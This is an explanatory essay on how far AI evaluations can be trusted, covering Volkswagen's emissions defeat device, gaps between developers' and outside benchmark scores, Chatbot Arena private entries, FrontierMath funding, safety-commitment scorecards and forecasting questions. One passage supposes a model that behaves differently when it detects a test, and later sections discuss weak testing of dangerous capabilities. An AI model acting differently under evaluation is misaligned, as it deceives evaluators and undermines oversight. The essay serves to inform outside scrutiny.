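A complete record of test results is of little use if the product behaves differently during the test. US regulators certify new cars partly by measuring their exhaust in a laboratory as they run through a set driving cycle on rollers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, May 2014) reported what three diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads.

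European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, wanted to know how diesel cars performed under American conditions, and was not looking for fraud. According to slides from West Virginia University (2019), it paid a team there about $69,000. The team fitted portable measuring equipment to the cars and drove them on motorways, through cities and up and down hills in California.

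One of the three cars emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. When the team took the two worst cars to California's certification laboratory, both passed, with emissions at about half the limit or less. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both were Volkswagens.

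Road driving may be harder on a car than a laboratory cycle, which could explain higher readings on the road. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that the United States had no road-test standard for such cars, so nobody could compare the two sets of figures exactly. But the team measured the cars on the road with warm engines, while part of the laboratory cycle starts with a cold engine, which usually emits more nitrogen oxides. That difference should have made the road readings lower. Thompson and colleagues still drew no conclusions beyond the three cars, and suggested technical reasons for some of the high readings, such as the cleaning cycle of one car's exhaust filter.

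After the study, the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the California Air Resources Board investigated and demanded an explanation from Volkswagen, which admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device". The board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software that detected an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. At other times the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had sold such cars since 2008, and neither manufacturers' own follow-up tests nor the federal agency's laboratory checks had revealed the problem.

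Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In the plea agreement, which the department published, the company accepted the prosecutors' account of the facts as true. This admission leaves no serious doubt that the deception was deliberate, which the road tests alone could not have shown.

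An AI developer could likewise give evaluators a version of a model that behaves better than the one it sells. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company planned it. The remedy for both, as with Volkswagen, is to test the released product under conditions that the developer did not choose and cannot easily recognise.

Outsiders can test a car without the manufacturer's interference more easily than they can test an AI model. Volkswagen could not monitor the researchers' road test or change the engine partway through. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see the test questions as they arrive and can change the model at any time. Outsiders have more control over a model whose weights they can download, but they cannot independently test a model that a company uses only internally.

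On California's roads, the researchers also directly measured the harm that the law limits, in the same units as the laboratory tests. For the most serious AI risks, nobody can wait for ordinary use to provide a comparable measurement. An outsider who wants to know whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon has to use another artificial test, and if its result differs from the developer's, either test could be misleading.

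## Developers' own test scores compared with outside measurements

Two testers can give an AI model the same test and honestly report very different scores. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the adapted harness carried over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

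Both figures are accurate. The lower one is fairer for comparing Astra with rival models on the same harness, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with software built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the foundation will now publish both kinds of result side by side.

### Why one model can have several scores

Extra attempts raise a score if the tester counts every problem the model solved in any attempt. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro two runs at the 48 hardest problems in FrontierMath, its collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems (13%) in each run and a total of eight distinct problems (17%) across both.

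A bigger computing budget can also raise a model's score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which models try to settle 68 open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt and $300 of computing for each. Astra solved two under those limits, and three more when Epoch gave it more attempts and larger budgets. Each of those three solutions cost more than the official $300 budget.

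Smaller differences in test settings can also change a score. Anthropic announced a score of 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings that testers often leave out of their reports, such as the wording of the prompt and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's answers). Network faults can lower a score as well. They interrupted 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath set, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that Epoch generally had to mark those wrong.

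Developers sometimes revise their figures during a launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra. The model's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next day. The reported FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That score covers a part of the test with only 41 private problems, so the three percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

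OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of its other changes favoured Anthropic's models. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card did not even give the number of items in the hallucination test, so an outsider could hardly judge which figure was better.

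For another tester to reproduce a score, or for a forecasting question to depend on it safely, the report needs to state:

- the exact version of the model, and whether customers can use it
- which questions the tester used, and how many
- the full prompt, the temperature and the reasoning level (how long the model may think)
- the harness and tools, preferably with the code
- the limits on computing, money and time for each question
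- the number of attempts, and whether the score is the average or the best
- how the tester graded answers and treated runs that crashed
- the margin of error

Readers also need to know who paid for the test and who had seen the questions beforehand.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

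Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers entered several private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. In a sample from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for vision.

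Several members of the team work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than rival models.

The team submitted private entries of its own to measure what a developer gains from them. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on different tests, scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

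In its reply, Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not meaningfully differ. That is correct, but a developer can benefit from random variation by keeping the higher score. The margins were about ±20 points. If they are 95% intervals, the higher of two identical copies' scores will on average be about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high.

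The two sides disagree more sharply about how much developers gain in practice. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gain, reporting about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions' scores vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

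New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer's choice of the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best at anything else. Arena considers this choice a benefit because the leaderboard helps developers find their strongest model. But the choice also disadvantages a rival that entered only one version.

Private entries also give a developer more of the public's questions, which it could use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the improvement might not carry over to human voters.

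Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that every provider could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. Large companies entered many more private versions than smaller ones, but it is unclear from the count whether the smaller ones knew they could. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the main point, that companies could test dozens of versions and publish only the winner. Arena later proposed that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of the private versions.

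The version on a leaderboard may also differ from the one that customers get. In 2025, Meta denied boosting Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. But Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch to produce 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, owned those problems, and could see most of the benchmark's answers. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required the company's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not that OpenAI had the solutions.

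Epoch AI explained OpenAI's access to FrontierMath in January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

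OpenAI had announced that o3 solved just over 25% of the problems, while other models solved about 2%. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 did so "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing on each answer. In April 2025, Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%.

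Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing or different questions (OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290). The model had also changed, as OpenAI's December figure came from a prerelease version (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much without OpenAI's records.

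Some critics asked whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Memorised answers would not explain the gap well, because OpenAI also had access to the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, and a model that had memorised them should have done well there too.

Epoch can look for such an advantage by comparing a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on problems Epoch has kept back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. On the three easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see in full and 42% of the rest. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the problems Epoch had kept back and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically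 significant, but Epoch had kept back the solutions to only 53 of the easier problems, too few to reliably distinguish a real 10-point advantage from chance.

The o3 scores come from a version of FrontierMath that Epoch replaced in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the second version, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. By September OpenAI had announced a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier for Astra. The errors in the first version remained through more than a year of published results, which is a reason to check outside tests as well as developers' own.

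Epoch also discloses much more than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and gives the full prompt, the computing limit and a list of corrections. Epoch independently developed and fully owns a newer set of unsolved problems. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to these problems, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

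### What broader comparisons found

Disputes over scores attract attention, so they may make developers' scores look less reliable than they generally are. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with its own runs for leading models released between 2023 and 2025, taking the best model from each developer. Most of the developers' scores were close to Epoch's, which suggested that systematic exaggeration was rare. But outsiders can easily repeat this test on a released model, so a developer that inflated its score would risk exposure. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about tests that only the developer can run.

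Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied how much developers report. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. They scored how well each covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and data labelers' working conditions. A subject got 0 if it was left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

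The gap probably overstates how much more diligent outside evaluators were than developers. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so those studies nearly always contained relevant results, whereas developers' reports lost points for every subject they skipped. The scores also measure detail, so a thorough account of a bad test could get a 3.

Gaps in reporting are harder to excuse when developers previously reported the same information. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models, one of whom said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation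 forces us." Outsiders cannot fill all the gaps, because only the developer knows how much energy it used or what it paid its data workers.

### Tests on which a low score is good news

Developers want high scores on most of the tests above. But they benefit from a low score on a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because a high score may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model one attempt, a small budget and a plain prompt. The score alone therefore can't show whether the model is safe or the test was weak.

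The effect could be large. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and the company's threshold were 80%, Astra would score below it with the standard harness and well above it with the adapted one. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, report an even wider gap for Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially and 99.95% with their harness. They have a product to promote, but the result still matters because an attacker would also look for the best available software.

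In one version of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the company's internal version of ExploitBench, a hacking test. Later versions of the announcement gave 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level it did not sell and that the company might restore the lower one. The lower score is right for customers comparing products, but the higher one is more relevant to judging what the model could do inside the company or in the hands of someone who stole it. OpenAI published both scores, so the difference is not evidence that it tested weakly on purpose.

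Reporting the best of many attempts exaggerates a model's ordinary performance, but on a test of dangerous capabilities the average can understate the risk, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. The attacker must also be able to recognise the success, which is easier when breaking into a computer than when designing a pathogen.

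Outside testing is less conclusive when the developer reports a low score. A higher score from an outside evaluator shows that the developer underestimated the model, but another low score may only mean that the evaluator had too little time or the wrong tools.

Developers have less incentive to score low on tests of abilities that also attract customers. Security firms will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, and OpenAI reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another hacking test, up from 30.3% for Sol. Willison read the announcement as a challenge to Anthropic's best model. Few legitimate customers will choose a model for its knowledge of weapons, so underestimates are a greater worry on biological tests.

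Readers can partly check whether a developer put too little effort into its tests for dangerous capabilities by comparing them with the tests it advertises. OpenAI noted in its announcement that its scores were "the maximum at any effort." If a company uses its best harness and highest reasoning level for mathematics tests but a single plain attempt for biological weapons tests, it should have to explain why.

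## Scorecards of AI companies' promises built from public documents

Outsiders cannot check most of AI developers' promises by running a test, as they can with a benchmark result. To find out whether a company attacks its own models before release, guards its model weights or protects staff who report problems, they usually have to start with what the company has published. Several groups read these documents systematically and publish the results as a *commitment tracker*, a scorecard that grades companies on whether they kept their promises.

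### Thirty questions about eight promises

Seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the three indicators for the promise to protect unreleased model weights were whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

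The team had to make 480 judgements, one for each of 30 indicators at each of 16 companies. They accepted only evidence that companies had released about themselves by 31 December 2024, and left out news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. They acknowledged that a company might keep a promise without publishing any proof, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

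Two members of the team scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people scoring at random would have agreed on about half. This means many scores depended on how a scorer read a vague promise. For example, one of the study's scoring tables gives Salesforce a point for running 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but another gives it none because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

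The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged about 40%. Membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, which accounts for less than 7 percentage points of that gap.

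Companies received some points without taking any action. They averaged 92% on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, largely because companies that generated neither got full marks. Cohere received 4 of its 13 points this way. If those four indicators were excluded, its score would fall from 43% to 35%.

### What a zero for weight security means

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. According to Wang and colleagues, 11 of the 16 scored zero, and none earned the full three points for showing that it protected its weights.

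The study defines a zero to mean only that its search did not find enough evidence to award a point. Sometimes the team found nothing relevant, and sometimes a company described security measures without saying that they covered model weights. Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, and Inflection restricted access to its data and code, but neither got the point for limiting access to weights. IBM and Nvidia sold security services to clients but did not clearly disclose using them on their own models. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started.

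Any of these companies might have had weak security, or strong security that it preferred not to describe to potential thieves. A few may have had little to protect. The team judged Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. The promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so Meta would have had to guard Llama 3.3 only before its release.

The average depends greatly on how a reader interprets the missing points. It also depends on Palantir's score. The study's introduction lists Palantir among the 11 companies with a zero, but in the appendix it gets all three points by default because it does not develop frontier models.

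| Reading of the evidence | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every unproved protection is absent, and Palantir scores zero | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| The same, but Palantir gets full marks by default | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| The same, but Palantir is left out | 8 of 45 | 18% |
| Half of the unproved protections exist in secret, Palantir left out | 26.5 of 45 | 59% |
| All of the unproved protections exist in secret, Palantir left out | 45 of 45 | 100% |

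The fourth row is only an illustration, since nobody outside the companies knows the right fraction. The true figure could even be below 18%, because the eight points the companies earned are based on their own descriptions of their security.

The interpretation also affects the overall scores. If Meta secretly had all three protections, its total would rise from 67% to 77%, the same as Google's published score. If every company had all three, the overall average would rise from 52% to about 60%.

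Security doesn't fully excuse complete silence. At least one company earned each of the three points, so some disclosure was evidently possible. Anthropic's policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, and a thief would learn little from that fact alone. A company that won't disclose even this much gives readers some reason for doubt. But a company with a poor programme could publish the same sentence and get the same point.

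A fairer scorecard would have separate labels for promises that a company has shown it kept, those it has broken, those that do not apply, and those for which evidence is missing. With Palantir labelled "does not apply", the weight-security results would be 8 "kept", 3 "does not apply" and 37 "unknown". Readers would see how little the public record shows about security, and would be less likely to read 17% as a measure of how well companies protect their models.

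### When silence should count as failure

A company can break some promises just by failing to publish a document. The Seoul signatories, for example, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so a signatory that wrote one but kept it secret would have broken that promise.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B−, and gave six companies an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies that had published a framework. The grades are based mostly on the policies as written, and also on companies' actions where there is evidence of them.

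Silence is also easy to score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, because the index measures disclosure. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power that went into a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. A developer that does not disclose its training data is opaque about that data, whatever its reasons. A reader would go wrong only by taking a high score as evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on the first edition of this index but applied it to promises that mostly did not require publication, so a zero in their scoring is harder to interpret.

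The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, covering more than their promises. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June, including company documents, benchmark results, investigative journalism and answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

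| | White House study | Seoul tracker | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| What it grades | Evidence of keeping eight promises | Safety frameworks promised at Seoul | Safety policies, conduct and test results |
| Date of evidence or results | December 2024 | February 2025 | June 2026 |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications | Mainly companies' published policies | Company publications, a survey, benchmarks and news reports |
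| Treatment of silence | Zero | No credit for a promise not publicly fulfilled | Left to the reviewers |
| Highest result | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, B− | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest result | Apple, 13% | Six companies, F | Mistral, F |

The institute left weight security out of its indicators because companies rarely disclose enough to assess it. This avoids treating secrecy as negligence, but a company with poor security loses no credit for it. The survey fills some other gaps. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but the survey gave other companies a way to describe theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Neither did xAI, for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it can lose credit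 both for not answering and for the information it leaves out.

The reviewers treated missing evidence in different ways. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Both observations were correct, but the lack of reports could mean either that staff had nothing to complain about or that they were afraid to speak.

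### Whether a policy exists, is good and is followed

A scorecard may measure whether a company has a policy, whether the policy is good, or whether the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute assesses all three separately for whistleblowing, with one indicator for how much of the policy is public, another for how its contents compare with international good practice, and a third for how the company has treated people who speak up. Meta's policy got reasonable marks for quality, but the reviewers lowered the company's governance grade because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it, which they could not have learned from the policy alone.

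Few indicators on any of these scorecards address the third question. In the White House study, seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting, a promise that a company keeps by publishing the required information. Outsiders can also check whether a company runs a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding faults) or belongs to an industry forum. But the points for internal red-teaming, access to weights and the authority of safety teams depend on the company's own account of its practices.

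Even so, reading these accounts closely can expose a weak claim. Meta cited its public documents about its models as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues did not count these documents toward that promise because they were looking for information that was not already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. The team could reject both claims without knowing anything about the companies' private conduct.

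The AI Safety Index more often grades what companies have done. Its nine indicators of current harms include benchmark results, reported incidents and military use. These help judge a company's products, but a poor benchmark score shows a broken promise only if the company had promised a particular score. For risk assessment, the institute set out to grade tests that companies had carried out, rather than tests they had promised. Its evidence about these tests still came largely from the companies, and it acknowledges that it could not verify their claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

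Missing evidence can also make the institute's conclusions sound firmer than they are. The institute says that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. But the public documents and survey could show only that no company had disclosed such a trial, so one may have gone unpublished.

Frameworks get plenty of attention when companies publish them and much less afterwards. When the companies signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, complained that people paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. Scorecards have since drawn more attention to what frameworks say. Checking whether companies follow them requires comparing each rule with what the company did when a model triggered it, and much of that evidence is inside the company.

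### What scorecards can change

A low grade may embarrass a company into publishing more, and a common set of questions makes it easier to see which companies have not answered. Some evidence for such effects comes from an older ranking, the 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, which graded technology companies on how they respected users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen, who drew on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign groups and concluded that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

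It is harder to show that the AI scorecards changed what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Summer 2026 index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching, and Meta might have published the framework anyway.

Repeated scorecards also provide a dated record of what companies promised. A company can quietly revise a policy, and a reader who sees only the latest version will not know what the company removed. The 2026 reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put this finding in its headline, so it reached readers who would not have compared the policy versions themselves.

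Small changes in grades are less informative. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below a C+, and in one passage the institute still calls it a C+. The institute had also added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so part of any change could come from the method rather than the company.

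### Paperwork, disclosure cultures and graders' opinions

A scorecard that gives points for documents can reward a company for producing more of them. Under one of the White House indicators, a company earns a point for reporting its model's limitations. Google got the point for a short section near the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it for listing the languages its model supported. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described several safety challenges, but the scorers gave OpenAI no point because the description was not comprehensive. A company could raise its score by adding a short "Limitations" section without learning anything new about its model.

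Grading from public documents also favours some companies over others. A Chinese developer that reports mainly to its regulator may leave outsiders little to grade. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law in each relevant area. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D− overall and DeepSeek an F, partly because none of them had published a safety framework. The institute credited much of their performance to Chinese regulation, and criticised them for deferring to the government instead of developing their own safety plans. That criticism depends on a view of what companies owe the public, and people used to a different system might reasonably disagree. But China's disclosure norms cannot explain all the low grades, since Mistral, a French company, came last and xAI, an American one, also failed.

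The graders' own views also have some influence on the results. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could keep every promise and still reject that call. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell how much a disputed indicator affected the result.

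The area most open to this objection is existential safety, meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in it. The overall score is the average of six areas, so a reader who thinks the reviewers were too pessimistic can estimate the score without this one. Removing it raises Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.9, close to a B, and leaves the top four companies in the same order. The reviewers' views about existential risk therefore affect the grades more than the ranking.

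Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also did well in the White House study, which used a different method and different graders. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both sets of graders relied heavily on documents from the same companies. A company that published a false account of its safety work could do well on both scorecards.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each one. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. Such reports would turn many of the unknowns into definite claims that outsiders could try to check.

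## Forecasting questions that depend on what developers report

Many forecasts about AI safety are in practice predictions of what companies will announce, whereas scorecards grade what companies have already published.

On sites such as Metaculus, people estimate the probability of an event, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. On a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 31 cents corresponds to a probability of about 31%. Either way, whoever writes the question has to say in advance how it will be settled. The *resolution criteria* state what counts as a Yes and by what date. The *resolution source* is the document or body whose statement decides the answer. If events no longer fit the criteria, the question may resolve as ambiguous, which usually means nobody wins or loses.

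The company that built an AI model is often the resolution source for forecasting questions about how dangerous the model is. Unlike a weather service resolving a question about rainfall, the company has an interest in the answer.

### Questions about OpenAI's own risk levels

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 about their forecasts for the end of 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part, counts eleven questions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Four of them depended on the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models. At the time, OpenAI rated each model from Low to Critical in four categories, before adding safeguards.

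The Metaculus question on model autonomy would resolve Yes if an AI system was "reported by OpenAI as of December 31st 2025" as Medium or higher. A matching question covered cybersecurity, and both resolved Yes. The table shows how these and other questions from the survey stood in spring 2025.

| Question for the end of 2025 | What would settle it | Position in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or higher on cybersecurity | OpenAI's report | Yes, because Deep Research reached Medium |
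| Medium or higher on model autonomy | OpenAI's report | Yes, because o3-mini reached Medium |
| High or higher on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | OpenAI's report | AI Digest expected to resolve it as ambiguous |
| High or higher on persuasion | OpenAI's report | AI Digest expected to resolve it as ambiguous |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs | A score from one attempt per problem | 70%; AI Digest did not count OpenAI's 71.7% for o3, the best of five attempts |
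| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | "Publicly reported" figures | xAI had bought the social network X, so AI Digest planned to estimate xAI's AI revenue itself |

A company's documents are a good resolution source when the question is about the documents. Metaculus asks how many leading AI companies will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034, and anyone will be able to read the guidelines. Other questions rely on outside organizations. Metaculus asked for the highest score on the Intelligence Index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, and one prediction market for 2026 depends on whether Epoch AI estimates that a training run has passed a certain size.

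### What a price of 31% means

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model will cross some danger threshold this year. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the developer will report it by the deadline. If it doesn't, there is still a 2% chance that the developer will report a crossing, perhaps out of caution. A question that resolves on the developer's report should then trade at

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.308

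or about 31%. The price is a good forecast of the report, but a reader who takes it as the chance of the event will think the danger about half as likely as it is.

A reader who knew the two reporting probabilities could recover the 0.6 by subtracting 0.02 from the price and dividing by 0.48, the difference between the two probabilities. In practice nobody knows those probabilities, and a 33% chance of the event with a 90% chance of a report if it happened would produce the same price.

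| Chance that the developer reports a crossing | Price when the true chance is 60% | Chance that the event happened anyway, after a No |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 58% |
| 50% | 31% | 43% |
| 90% | 55% | 13% |

The last column matters to anyone who later uses the question as a historical record. With a 50% reporting chance, models will have crossed the threshold in 43% of the questions that resolve No. The forecasting site will still reward people who gave low probabilities, so over time forecasters learn to predict what developers will announce rather than whether models cross thresholds.

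A change in price is just as hard to interpret. If a new law raised the chance of reporting from 50% to 90%, the price would rise from 31% to 55% even if the danger stayed the same.

### How a resolution can change without a false statement

OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, in the middle of the period the AI Digest survey covered. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through other rules, such as restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning. AI Digest therefore concluded that it could not settle the persuasion question, or the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

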